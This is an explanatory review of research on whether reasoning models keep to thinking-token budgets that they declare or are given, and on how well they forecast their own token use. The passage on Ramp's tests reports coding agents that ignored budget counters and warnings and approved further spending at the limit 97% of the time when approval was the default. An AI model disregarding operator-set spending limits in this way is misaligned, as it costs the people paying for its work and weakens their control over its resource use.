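# Can a reasoning model's own stated thinking budget be relied on to control how long it thinks?

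## What is a self-declared thinking budget, and what would relying on it mean?

A self-declared thinking budget is a number that a reasoning model writes at the start of its output to state how many tokens it will use on a problem. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, that a language model reads and writes. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, made up of thinking tokens, before it gives a final answer. Some models can open with a line such as "I will use 800 tokens", but it is unclear whether anyone can use that line to control the length of what follows, because nothing in the way these models produce text forces the length to match the number.

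### How a model stops thinking

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, the network takes in all the text so far and scores every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token according to those scores, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. Most reasoning models put their working between two special tokens, an opening marker and an end marker. Raschka points out in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that the markers don't improve the reasoning; they let software separate the working from the answer and, if the provider wishes, hide the working. The thinking stops when the software picks the end marker, which could happen at any step. The realised length, the number of tokens the model actually used, therefore depends on hundreds or thousands of separate picks.

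Reasoning models learn to write long working largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt with a reward, and an update to the network makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek-R1, whose training recipe became public in early 2025, was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its working between markers, but not for what the working contained. Developers can also include length in the reward. According to Raschka, Kimi K3's developers scored a response at −1 on simple checkable tasks if it ran past its token budget.

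Longer reasoning costs more because providers charge for the tokens a model uses to think. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output tokens, although API customers never see them, and says a request typically uses a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. Google also charges for both thinking and answer tokens. If a response uses 8,000 thinking tokens and 300 answer tokens, the answer makes up under 4% of the tokens the customer pays for. Longer reasoning also takes more time, since each step can't start until the one before it finishes.

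Some of this thinking is wasted. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) surveys a large literature on "overthinking", the tendency to write long and redundant reasoning even for trivial questions. *SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of QwQ-32B, an open model that produced 13 different solutions when asked to add 2 and 3. A thinking budget that a model stated in advance and reliably kept to would therefore be useful.

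### Where a budget can come from

A requested budget is a token target that a user or the surrounding software puts in the model's context. The model reads it as text and can disregard it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 thought for about 8,000 tokens whatever budget the prompt gave. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* calls its numeric budget "a target rather than a strict cap", and Google warns that a model might "overflow or underflow the token budget". A newer kind of budget, described in Anthropic's *Task budgets*, keeps a running countdown in the context throughout a long job with many tool calls. Anthropic also calls this a "soft hint, not a hard cap".

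Both companies now direct customers of their newer models to use effort settings instead of numeric thinking budgets. These settings are coarse levels, such as low, medium and high, that the model has learned in training to respond to. Claude models numbered 4.7 and later reject requests that contain the old numeric setting. Because an effort setting doesn't specify a number of tokens, nobody can check whether a model has kept to it.

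A self-declared budget is a token target that the model writes in its own output before it starts the work. The model in *SelfBudgeter*, for instance, opens each response with an integer in a budget field and then solves the problem. Like a budget requested by a user, the integer becomes part of the context for every later step, and it may or may not shift the scores of later tokens, including the end marker. The model can depart from its own number as easily as from a user's. A user can also fill in the budget field and let the model continue from there, which is called prefilling. A prefilled budget is not self-declared, because the model did not generate the number.

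Software outside the model enforces a hard cap. It is the only one of these limits that the model cannot disregard, because it overrides the model's choice of token, while a budget in the text can only influence that choice. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) uses a program that counts thinking tokens and, at the limit, sets the score of every token except the end marker to minus infinity, so only the end marker can come next. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) get the same result in *s1* by appending the end marker themselves.

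That reliability covers only the length. In one run, Verma (2026, *Inference for Reasoning Models*) limited the whole output of the open model Qwen3-8B to 256 tokens with thinking switched on. The model used all 256 for thinking, its average answer was zero tokens long, and its accuracy was 8.4%. OpenAI warns customers that they can pay for reasoning and receive no visible answer. A cap on the thinking alone leaves room for an answer, but the model has to answer from unfinished reasoning. Raschka recounts that NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on reasoning cut off at random points to prepare it for this.

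A self-declared budget is appealing because a model that picked a sensible limit for each question and finished within it would rarely need to be cut off.

### Forecast, commitment and control

If a model writes "I will use 800 tokens", a user could treat the statement as a forecast, a commitment or a control, and each interpretation requires a different test.

As a forecast, a stated budget of 800 tokens is accurate if the model thinks for about 800 tokens, and inaccurate if it thinks for much more or much less. Why it is accurate doesn't matter. For example, the model may usually need about 800 tokens for geometry problems of this kind, and training may have made the number it states track the kind of problem. Someone deciding whether to wait for the answer or do something else in the meantime needs a forecast.

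A stated budget of 800 tokens, read as a commitment, is a ceiling. The model keeps the commitment if it stops thinking within 800 tokens, and it must do so even on a question that would otherwise have taken 3,000. An operator who reserves computing capacity, or a customer with a spending limit, needs this kind of commitment and will not mind if the model finishes early.

For a stated budget to work as a control, changing it has to change how long the model thinks. If someone lowers the number to 400 and keeps the question the same, the thinking should get shorter. Testing this requires intervening on the number. Collecting more budgets that the model chose itself can't settle the matter, because the difficulty of the question may affect both the budget and the length of the thinking.

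A declared budget can accurately predict how long a model thinks without controlling it. Suppose a model declares 800 tokens and uses 790. If a researcher prefills a declaration of 400 on the same question and the model still uses 790, its original declaration was a good forecast, but changing the declaration did not change how long it thought. Another model might declare 10,000 tokens on every question and never use more than 1,500. It always stays within its declared budget, but the declarations are useless for planning.

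A third invented model uses 1,400 tokens when the field holds 400, 1,800 when it holds 800, and 2,200 when it holds 1,200. It overshoots every time, so the number fails as a commitment and as a forecast. The number still works as a control, with a large offset, because each extra token in the field adds one token of thinking. A user who had noticed the pattern could set the field to 1,000 less than the length they wanted, provided they never wanted less than 1,000 tokens.

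Two slopes measure the difference. The observational slope is how much the actual thinking length increases per extra declared token when the model chooses the number. The intervention slope is the same quantity when someone else changes the number but keeps the question the same. The speedometer model could have an observational slope close to one and an intervention slope of zero.

### Measuring adherence

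The most direct measure is the adherence error, which Verma defines for requested budgets and which works just as well for declared ones:

adherence error = (realised length − budget) / budget

A value of zero means the model used exactly its budget, +1 means it used twice the budget, and −0.5 means it used half. When Verma requested 256 thinking tokens from Qwen3-8B, the model used 433 on average, which gives (433 − 256) / 256 = +0.69.

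The band rate is the share of responses whose realised length falls within a given percentage of the budget. At a 20% band, a declared budget of 800 tokens counts as met if the response uses 640 to 960. At a 50% band the range is 400 to 1,200, so a band rate means little without its width. Muennighoff and colleagues used an earlier version of this measure, a "Control" score, which is the share of evaluation runs whose thinking tokens fall between a set minimum and maximum. They usually set only the maximum, which makes their score closer to a test of commitment.

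Correlation is a looser measure, which shows whether larger declarations go with longer thinking. It runs from −1 to +1. For each response, we subtract the average declaration from the declared number and the average length from the realised length, then multiply the two differences. The correlation is the sum of these products divided by the square root of (the sum of the squared declared differences × the sum of the squared realised differences).

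The table gives five invented questions. Models A and B declare the same budgets and then behave differently.

| Question | Declared | Realised, A | Error, A | Realised, B | Error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 230 | +0.15 | 520 | +1.60 |
| 2 | 400 | 380 | −0.05 | 960 | +1.40 |
| 3 | 800 | 1,000 | +0.25 | 2,080 | +1.60 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1,140 | −0.05 | 2,880 | +1.40 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2,300 | +0.15 | 5,000 | +1.50 |

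Model A has an average adherence error of +0.09. All of its five responses except question 3 fall within 20% of the declared budget, and all five fall within 50%, so its band rates are 80% and 100% at those widths. Its correlation is 2,320,000 / √(2,048,000 × 2,686,400), or about 0.989.

Model B has an average adherence error of +1.50 and a band rate of zero at either width. It uses very nearly 2.5 times the thinking it declares, so a customer who took its numbers at face value would pay for two and a half times the thinking they expected. Its correlation is about 0.999, higher than model A's. This high correlation shows that the declarations rank the questions well and that multiplying them by 2.5 would give a good forecast, but correlation is unaffected by a constant multiplier, so it does not measure whether the model keeps to the number it declared.

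Conversely, a model that declares 800 on every question in a set of similar ones, and uses between 750 and 850 each time, has a perfect band rate but an undefined correlation, because the formula divides by zero when the declarations never vary. Correlation also tends to rise when a test set mixes very easy and very hard questions, as the table does.

The average adherence error can mislead because overshoots and undershoots cancel. Verma's +0.69 at a request for 256 tokens and −0.28 at a request for 1,024 average to about +0.2, which describes neither result. The error also cannot fall below −1 but has no upper limit. The model that declares 10,000 tokens and uses 800 scores −0.92, even though it stayed within its budget. For someone who only needs a ceiling, the share of responses over budget is the better statistic.

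None of these measures tests whether a declared budget controls how long a model thinks. Model A chose the budget itself in every row of the table, so its apparent dependability doesn't show that changing the budget would change how long it thinks. On question 3, it declared 800 tokens and used 1,000. If someone prefilled a budget of 400 instead, it might use 500 tokens or 1,000 again, and the table is compatible with both.

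### Looking inside the model

Prefilling changes the text, while two other techniques work on activations, the numbers the network computes internally at each token. These techniques are relevant to whether a model has any estimate of length that it could declare.

A probe is a simple predictor, often a linear classifier, that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations. If it succeeds on examples it has not seen, the activations carry information about that fact. Early in the working, the probes in *ChainSearch* (2026) could predict well above chance whether the final answer would be correct.

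Activation steering changes a model's activations while it is writing, usually by adding a fixed direction to them, and researchers observe the effect on the output. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) builds such a direction from the difference between the average activations just before the reasoning ends and just before it continues to another step, and uses it to shorten or prolong the reasoning. *ChainSearch* cautions that a direction that lets a probe predict an outcome well may still be a poor choice for steering.

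## Do models keep to a budget in their context without being trained to?

Models mostly don't keep to a budget without being trained to, although a number in the prompt often changes how long they think a little, and in one test changed it a lot. Almost all the evidence comes from budgets requested in the prompt. The researchers varied the number while keeping the questions the same, so the results show whether changing the budget changes the length of thinking, as well as whether models keep to the budget. If models followed a number just because it was in their context, a budget they stated themselves would work on any reasoning model without further training.

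### Token targets in the prompt

In an early test from 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* gave DeepSeek-R1 problems from AIME 2024, a hard US mathematics competition for school students. The prompt asked the model to think for a given number of tokens, give or take 100, and to "take the budget very seriously and keep track of it". The test used six budgets between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens.

DeepSeek-R1 thought for about 8,000 tokens at every setting. Raising the requested budget from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens lengthened the average response by about 20%, and raising it from 2,000 to 32,000 added only 5%. The adherence error was therefore around +7 at the lowest budget and −0.75 at the highest. The average error was close to zero when the request was 8,000 tokens, but the model thought for about as long when asked for 2,000 or 32,000. Only one response mentioned the budget, and two other wordings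 of the prompt produced the same pattern. The researchers suggest that this is because the model's training never rewarded it for keeping to a requested length. That is plausible, because a much smaller model did keep to requested budgets once they rewarded it for doing so.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models adjusted their thinking length more. Verma asked two of them for 256, 512 and 1,024 thinking tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and repeated the test with five random seeds. Qwen3-8B used 433, 667 and 735 tokens on average. It exceeded the 256-token budget on 82.5% of problems and the 1,024-token budget on 15.7%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model that activates only part of its network for each token, used 397, 479 and 565. For both models, accuracy varied no more across the three budgets than it did between seeds.

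Verma concludes that each model moves towards a length that the problem determines, and that the prompted budget "did not reduce cost when decreased". The figures don't support the second claim. Qwen3-8B used 41% fewer thinking tokens when the request was 256 than when it was 1,024. Between 256 and 512, each extra requested token added about 0.91 tokens of thinking ((667 − 433) / 256), an intervention slope close to one. Between 512 and 1,024, the slope drops to 0.13. For the larger model, the two slopes are 0.32 and 0.17. On these easy problems, the models didn't keep to the requested budget, but changing it partly controlled how long they thought, mostly between 256 and 512 tokens.

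A third test found that the announced limit had almost no effect on thinking length. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, gave Qwen3-14B limits from 512 to 16,384 tokens on two multiple-choice benchmarks, the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from the broader MMLU-Pro. Doubling the limit lengthened the thinking by about 1% on both.

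| Model and test | Requested budget | Realised length | Increase in request | Increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 1,000 to 32,000 | about 8,000 throughout | 32× | about 1.3× |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 256 to 1,024 | 433 to 735 (mean) | 4× | 1.7× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSM8K | 256 to 1,024 | 397 to 565 (mean) | 4× | 1.4× |
| Qwen3-14B, GPQA Diamond | 512 to 16,384 | 3,740.5 to 3,925 (median) | 32× | 1.05× |
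| Qwen3-14B, MMLU-Pro | 512 to 16,384 | 881 to 929 (median) | 32× | at most 1.05× |

On GPQA Diamond, the share of Qwen3-14B's responses that met the limit rose from 1.9% at 512 tokens to 99.2% at 16,384. This is because the higher limits exceeded the length the model would have written anyway, so testing only generous limits would wrongly suggest that it keeps to them almost perfectly.

It is unclear why the two Qwen3 models in Verma's test responded so much more than Qwen3-14B. Thinking length can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-14B's thinking on MMLU-Pro was not much longer than Qwen3-8B's on GSM8K. The models, questions and prompt wording all differed, and neither study varied them one at a time.

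Carlon and colleagues separated the effect of the number from the effect of asking for brevity. Their prompt with a token limit shortened typical thinking by 12–17% compared with no such prompt, and the size of the limit made little difference. In a further experiment on MMLU-Pro, telling the model to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer cut median thinking length from 1,083 tokens to 679. It also raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5% when software stopped the thinking at 512 tokens. Telling the model exactly when the software would stop it brought no clear gain in accuracy. Qwen3-14B evidently thinks less when asked to be brief, but the specific limit it is given hardly matters. This is a problem for a self-declared budget, since "I will use 800 tokens" states a number without asking for brevity.

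Results on programming tasks are also mixed. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven small open models with a limit of about 32,000 output tokens. For several pairs of model and benchmark, more than half of the responses reached the limit before the model had finished thinking. Instructions in the prompt made this much less common for some models, but not consistently, and they sometimes reduced accuracy. Of the responses that reached the limit while still thinking, 94% contained a loop, defined as at least three full repeats of the same text covering 2,000 characters or more. A number near the start of the context seems unlikely to get a model out of such a loop. Looping may be less common in ordinary use, though, because the study always picked the top-scoring token, which tends to encourage repetition.

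Properties of reasoning other than length are also hard to control by instruction. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) found that models follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word, less often than instructions about their answers.

### TALE, where the model estimates the budget

The closest published approach to a self-declared budget in a model not trained to follow one seems to be TALE, from *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, December 2024). TALE calls the same model twice. In the first call, the model estimates the minimum number of tokens needed for a complete and accurate response to the question. Software then copies the estimate into a second prompt, which contains the question and an instruction to think step by step in fewer than that many tokens. The model therefore receives its own estimate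 as an ordinary requested budget before it starts on the problem.

The method cut GPT-4o-mini's average output on six sets of mathematics problems from 461 tokens to 149, while accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.0%. The loss was larger on college-level problems, where accuracy fell from 78% to 70%. OpenAI's o3-mini was the only reasoning model tested that had a separate thinking stage. Its output on the college-level problems fell from 1,164 tokens to 678, and it lost less than one point of accuracy.

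These savings don't show that the length followed the stated budget. Han and colleagues compared TALE with a step-by-step prompt that set no budget, so the savings include whatever any request for a short answer would have achieved. The MMLU-Pro result for Qwen3-14B suggests that such a request could account for most of the savings, although that was a different model with much longer reasoning.

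Han and colleagues also found that a very small budget can produce more tokens than a moderate one, a pattern they call "token elasticity". In their example, a word problem, GPT-4o-mini wrote 258 tokens with no budget, 86 when the prompt asked for fewer than 50, and 157 when it asked for fewer than 10. The intervention slope is therefore negative between budgets of 50 and 10. The researchers saw the same rebound in GPT-4o-mini and Yi-lightning when they repeatedly halved the budget on a sample of college-level problems.

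Their explanation is that the model can't meet such a tight limit and goes back to its longer style. This is a guess, since they measured only lengths, and the 157 tokens the model wrote with a 10-token budget is still well short of the 258 it wrote with no limit. Neither DeepSeek-R1 nor Verma's Qwen3 models showed a rebound, but the budgets in those tests were less extreme. A budget of 256 tokens is about a third of what Qwen3-8B used under its loosest budget, whereas 10 tokens is 4% of 258.

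The rebound matters for self-declared budgets because a model might badly underestimate how much thinking a hard question needs. If it responds to its own number as GPT-4o-mini did to the request for 10 tokens, a very low budget could make it think longer than a moderate one would. An operator who pushed declared budgets down to save money would then, at some point, start to pay more.

### Ceilings and effort settings

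Users often set a budget through a provider's interface instead of writing it in the prompt. If thinking length doesn't change with the budget, the model may have ignored the number, or the provider may never have passed it on. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, encountered this ambiguity while studying whether longer thinking reduces decision biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Kraishan sent short management scenarios to models from four families through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers, with requested ceilings of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens, and logged how many tokens each call used.

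| Model | Mean at 1,024 | Mean at 4,096 | Mean at 8,192 | Treatment of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 | Honoured |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 | Converted to an effort level |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 | Not enforced |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 | Not enforced |

GPT-5.1 did about the same amount of thinking under all three ceilings, but it never received them as numbers. According to the gateway's documentation, OpenAI's reasoning models accept only an effort level, so the gateway converted each ceiling into one. GPT-5.1's flat row is therefore no evidence that it disregards numeric budgets.

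DeepSeek-R1 went over the 1,024-token ceiling on 79% of calls, and Qwen3 on 52%. The documentation doesn't cover how the companies hosting these open models treat a ceiling. They may have dropped it, so these results aren't evidence that the models failed to follow a budget in their context. DeepSeek-R1 used about 1,600 tokens on the management scenarios and about 8,000 on AIME problems, a far larger difference than any change of budget produced in either study.

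Claude Haiku 4.5 never exceeded its ceiling. At the highest ceiling, it used under 8% of its allowance on average, so staying within it was easy. The averages don't show why usage rose from 437 to 620 tokens. The model may have adjusted to the ceiling, or software may have cut off the longest responses at 1,024 tokens and pulled the average down.

Developers do train models to respond to effort settings, so if even these had little effect, an untrained response to a number would look still less promising. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran OpenAI's two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, at low, medium and high effort on six reasoning tasks. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as much at high effort as at low. Effort made more difference on tasks that need longer thinking, such as checking whether statements are logically consistent, but the differences were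 still small compared with those between tasks. At every effort level, the average thinking length on a task had a correlation of about 0.89 with how long people took to do it.

Hu and Wang conclude that the setting works as an upper limit, and that training has already fixed how the model divides its tokens among questions. The experiment doesn't show whether the setting is a limit or just has a weak effect on easy questions, because either would leave short arithmetic answers unchanged.

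The effort setting had more effect on harder material. When Carlon and colleagues tested the same two models on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, lower effort made the models stop sooner. They also cut high-effort reasoning off at the length where a low- or medium-effort run had finished, and the lower-effort run's answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate. Most of that advantage at short lengths came from the lower-effort run having finished. A trained setting can therefore shorten thinking noticeably when there is a lot of it to shorten.

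No published test appears to have given a numeric thinking budget to the frontier models of late 2026. The closest is *think harder*, a blog post by the company Raindrop, which compared effort settings with phrases in the prompt on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Adding "think hard" at low effort brought GPT-5.6 Sol to 114 reasoning tokens, about the same as the 113 it used at high effort without the phrase. At maximum effort, the phrase raised the count from 144 to 210. "Keep your reasoning brief" usually lowered the count. So recent models do adjust how long they think when the prompt asks in ordinary words, much as Qwen3-14B did, but nobody seems to have tested whether giving a number of tokens adds anything.

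### A live counter for coding agents

A model can't easily keep to 800 tokens without an accurate count of how many it has used. One remedy is to give it the running total. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* tested this on coding agents, models that work through a software task over many steps by running commands and reading the results. Ramp sells companies tools for controlling their spending, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that agents can't control their own spending.

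The main agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, working on bug reports from real software projects with a budget of 50,000 tokens per task. Ramp added a counter of tokens used and remaining to the prompt, with a warning that going over budget would stop the run and fail the task. In over 14,000 messages from several model families, no agent mentioned the budget. Success rates, average spending and the number of steps did not change meaningfully. Ramp then told the agent that its score would fall as its token use rose, and again saw no change. Ramp also offered a tool for requesting more budget, which the agent never used in over 5,000 steps.

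The lack of any reference to the budget doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 ignored the counter, because it could have considered the counter in its hidden reasoning without mentioning it in a message. The unchanged spending is stronger evidence, since a counter that influenced the agent should have changed what it did. However, Ramp's post doesn't give the spending figures, so readers can't judge how small an effect the test could have detected.

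Next, Ramp made the agent decide at the limit whether to continue. When approval was the default and the agent had to choose "deny" explicitly to stop, it approved more spending 97% of the time. When the prompt presented the two options neutrally, approval fell to 79%. A high approval rate is not unreasonable in itself, since stopping meant abandoning a task the agent had been told to finish. But the state of the work was the same under both wordings, so the 18-point difference suggests that approval partly reflects how the prompt is worded rather than the agent's judgement about the value of further work.

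Handing the decision to a separate model did not help much. Six models received a summary of the work so far on 100 unfinished tasks, half of which would succeed with more budget. They decided correctly on 49% to 67% of the tasks, where guessing would get 50%. When Ramp gave them the actual probability of success, all six were right every time, so their errors came from poor estimates of that probability. Incorrect advice from "a colleague" lowered their accuracy to between 6% and 52%. Ramp writes that four of the models approved nearly every request, but its table shows those four turning down 40% to 52% of the tasks that would fail.

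Ramp, which sells spending controls, suggests that models ignore the meter because nothing in their training rewarded frugality. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, whose researchers had no such product to sell, gave essentially the same explanation for its own result. Neither group tested the explanation on the model that had ignored the budget.

### What carries over to a number the model writes itself

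There seems to be no published test of whether a reasoning model, without being trained to, keeps to a token budget it writes at the start of its own output. TALE comes close, but it moves the model's number into a new prompt and adds an instruction to stay below it. Any conclusion about whether untrained models keep to budgets they set themselves therefore rests on results for budgets set in the prompt.

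Results for requested budgets may also apply to declared ones, because both put a number in the model's context. DeepSeek-R1 barely changed its length even when the prompt told it to take the budget seriously. A bare integer that the model wrote itself lacks that emphasis, so if anything it would probably have less effect.

These results may not apply to a budget the model declares, because the model writes that number itself, directly before thinking, and may continue from its own text differently from how it responds to a user's. None of these experiments varied the number's position or who wrote it. Qwen3-8B's slope of 0.91 between 256 and 512 tokens also shows that some models do respond to a figure under some conditions, but it is unclear from the studies so far which conditions matter.

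The adherence figures carry over to budgets a model sets itself much less well than the evidence on control does. In the tests on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the researchers chose budgets without regard to how long each question would take, and many of the large errors come from that mismatch. A model that picks its own budget can avoid the mismatch by declaring roughly the length it was going to write anyway. If DeepSeek-R1 had declared 8,000 tokens for every AIME question, it would have appeared to keep to its budget very well on average, even though changing the number hardly affected how much it wrote. Whether an untrained model can keep to its own budgets therefore depends mostly on how well it can predict the length of its work.

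## How well can a model forecast the length of its own work?

Models can usually tell a much longer job from a shorter one, but they are poor at estimating how long either will take. Before a task starts, a coding agent forecasts its own token use about as well as a simple statistical predictor trained on earlier runs, but once the work is under way, its forecasts are much worse than the predictor's. Reasoning models also seem to leave part of their reasoning out of the estimate. It is unclear whether the forecasts draw on anything beyond how hard the task looks, because nobody seems to have run the comparison on length that would test this.

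### Word counts for a scheduler

Researchers were asking models to predict the length of their responses before reasoning models existed. A server usually processes several requests together as a batch, and the short responses wait for the longest one. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Response Length Perception and Sequence Scheduling*, give an example in which this waiting wasted 66% of the tokens computed. They wanted the server to group requests whose responses would be similar in length, so they needed a length forecast for each response.

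Zheng and colleagues first prompted each model to write its expected word count on the first line and then respond. On 175 everyday instructions, GPT-4's forecast was off by 22 words on average, Claude's by 37 and ChatGPT's by 51. They then compared the same kind of forecast with a response the model wrote to the original instruction alone, with no forecast in its context. GPT-4's error rose to 100 words, Claude's to 63 and ChatGPT's to 89. For two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, the error hardly changed.

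Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that GPT-4 and Claude fitted their responses to the number on the first line, while the Vicuna models almost ignored it. If so, the error of 22 words makes GPT-4 look like a better forecaster than it is, because the number was partly a target. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number, since the second prompt also left out the request for an estimate, which may itself have changed the response. The models also gave short answers and had no separate thinking stage, so a reasoning model might not fit thousands of thinking tokens to a number in the same way. Still, measuring forecasting alone requires keeping the forecast out of the context in which the model does the work.

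For their request scheduler, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on 10,000 instructions to output only a predicted response length. This cut the model's average error by about two thirds, and grouping requests by these forecasts raised the server's throughput by 86%. The forecasts didn't have to be reliable, because software cut off any response that ran past the longest forecast in its batch and reran it later.

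### Coding agents before they start

Forecasting is harder for a coding agent, whose work may take dozens of steps and depends on what it finds along the way. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with the code they refer to. Each model first had to forecast how many input and output tokens it would take to fix the bug, without fixing it. It could read the code and run existing tests, and the prompt included one worked example of an estimate.

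The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means the forecasts account for about 15% of the variation (0.39²). GPT-5.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder came close, and Gemini 3 Pro did much worse. Input tokens were harder to forecast for every model except Kimi K2, which reached 0.38. An agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step, so an error in the expected number of steps has a large effect on the input total. The output figures are therefore closer to what a thinking budget would cover, although they also include code and commands.

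All eight models underestimated their token use. They may have copied the scale of the worked example in the prompt, so Bai and colleagues removed the example. Most models then stopped following the instruction to estimate. The two that still did, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, underestimated by more than before, and their correlations were only 0.12 to 0.21. So some of the modest skill in the main test evidently came from the example.

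The estimate can also be expensive. GPT-5.2's forecast cost less than 6% as much as the task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost 32% as much, but the forecasts from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 each cost more than twice as much as the task. The more expensive forecasts were not better. A budget written in one line before the model starts thinking would cost almost nothing, but the model would have to write it without first looking into the problem.

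Some of the error is unavoidable, because when the same agent repeated a task, its longest run used about twice as many tokens as its shortest.

### Forecasts during a run

A forecast can improve as the work proceeds, and *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) measured by how much. TokenCast is an outside forecaster that doesn't call a language model. It fits decision trees to the records of finished runs, using features such as the wording of the task, the tokens spent so far and recent tool errors. The study compared its forecasts with the agents' own predictions, using 240 tasks from four benchmarks and six agent models. To make its predictions, each agent inspected the task before starting, as in Bai and colleagues' study, and later received the record of the run so far.

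The table gives the average forecast error on SWE-bench Verified in thousands of tokens. The "Constant" forecaster always predicts the median from earlier runs. Forecasts made before the run are for total token use, and those made during it are for the tokens remaining.

| Agent | Before: constant | Before: self | Before: TokenCast | During: constant | During: self | During: TokenCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
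| GPT-5.4 | 179 | 152 | 144 | 130 | 126 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171 | 139 | 151 | 133 | 122 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 193 | 164 | 158 | 151 | 132 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 232 | 195 | 213 | 177 | 158 | 106 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 284 | 221 | 192 | 198 | 173 | 124 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 302 | 265 | 272 | 218 | 214 | 152 |

For forecasts made before the run, the agents and TokenCast both had average errors about 17% below the constant's. Over all four benchmarks, the agent beat TokenCast in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. For forecasts made during the run, TokenCast's error on SWE-bench Verified was 39% below the constant's, compared with only 8% for the agents, and TokenCast beat the agents in all 24 combinations. The agents had access to the record of the run but made little use of it.

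In one run, TokenCast updated its forecast of token use while a GPT-5.4 agent was fixing a bug in a Python data library. The first forecast was about 195,000 tokens, and the agent eventually used 243,371. After the 14th call to the model, an incompatible library stopped the agent from reproducing the bug, and the forecast rose to 282,000. One call later the agent had found a workaround, and the forecast fell to 252,000. A budget declared only at the start can't reflect events like these.

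The agents were also overconfident. Ouyang and colleagues asked for a range that should contain the true total 90% of the time. In forecasts made before the run, the agents' ranges contained it 53% of the time and TokenCast's 82%. TokenCast had an advantage, because the researchers had adjusted its ranges on separate tasks. Still, a customer who reserved tokens up to the top of an agent's range would run short far more often than the range implies.

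Using the agent's own forecasts to enforce a token budget worked worse than simply stopping runs when they reached the budget. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 recorded GPT-5.4 runs under seven token budgets and stopped each run once the tokens already used plus the forecast of those still needed exceeded the budget. With the agent's forecasts, runs used 300,000 tokens on average, including 166,000 to make the forecasts, and 44% finished. With a plain cut-off at the budget, runs used 215,000 tokens on average and 60% finished. With TokenCast, 60% also finished, using an average of 173,000 tokens.

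TokenCast needs records of similar tasks to outperform self-prediction. When Ouyang and colleagues tested it on a type of task it had no records of, its error was 31% higher than self-prediction's in forecasting a single call and 47% higher in forecasting the rest of a run. With records of 20 tasks of that type, it was again the more accurate of the two. Self-prediction is therefore most useful for unfamiliar types of task, before such records exist.

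### Why a model may leave out its own reasoning

None of these tests separates thinking tokens from the rest of the output. The closest evidence is about time rather than tokens. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or summarizing a text, and then timed them. GPT-5's typical estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.35. Large errors in seconds are unsurprising, because a prompt doesn't show a model how fast its hardware is. On a fixed machine, though, time is roughly proportional to tokens, and Garikaparthi ran Qwen3-8B on the same hardware with its thinking mode off and on.

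Turning thinking on raised the correlation between Qwen3-8B's estimates and the actual durations from 0.18 to 0.44. (The paper's appendix gives 0.03 instead of 0.18, but neither figure is distinguishable from zero on 68 tasks.) The typical estimate fell from 78% of the actual duration to 59%. The higher correlation needn't mean the model forecast better. If thinking takes longer on hard tasks, actual durations will follow difficulty more closely, and so will correlate better with any estimate based on difficulty.

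Garikaparthi concludes that the model does not account for its own reasoning, but the figures suggest that it accounted for some of it. Thinking mode produced three to five times as many output tokens and took proportionally longer. If the estimates had stayed the same, the typical estimate would have fallen to between 0.16 and 0.26 of the actual duration, well below the 0.59 Garikaparthi measured. Either the estimates rose too, or the limit of 2,048 tokens per response held the actual durations down.

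GPT-5's results at different effort settings also suggest that estimates don't increase as much as the reasoning does. Its typical estimate was 8.9 times too long at low effort and 3.8 times too long at high effort. The forecasts looked better at high effort because the work took longer, which brought the actual durations closer to estimates that had been far too long.

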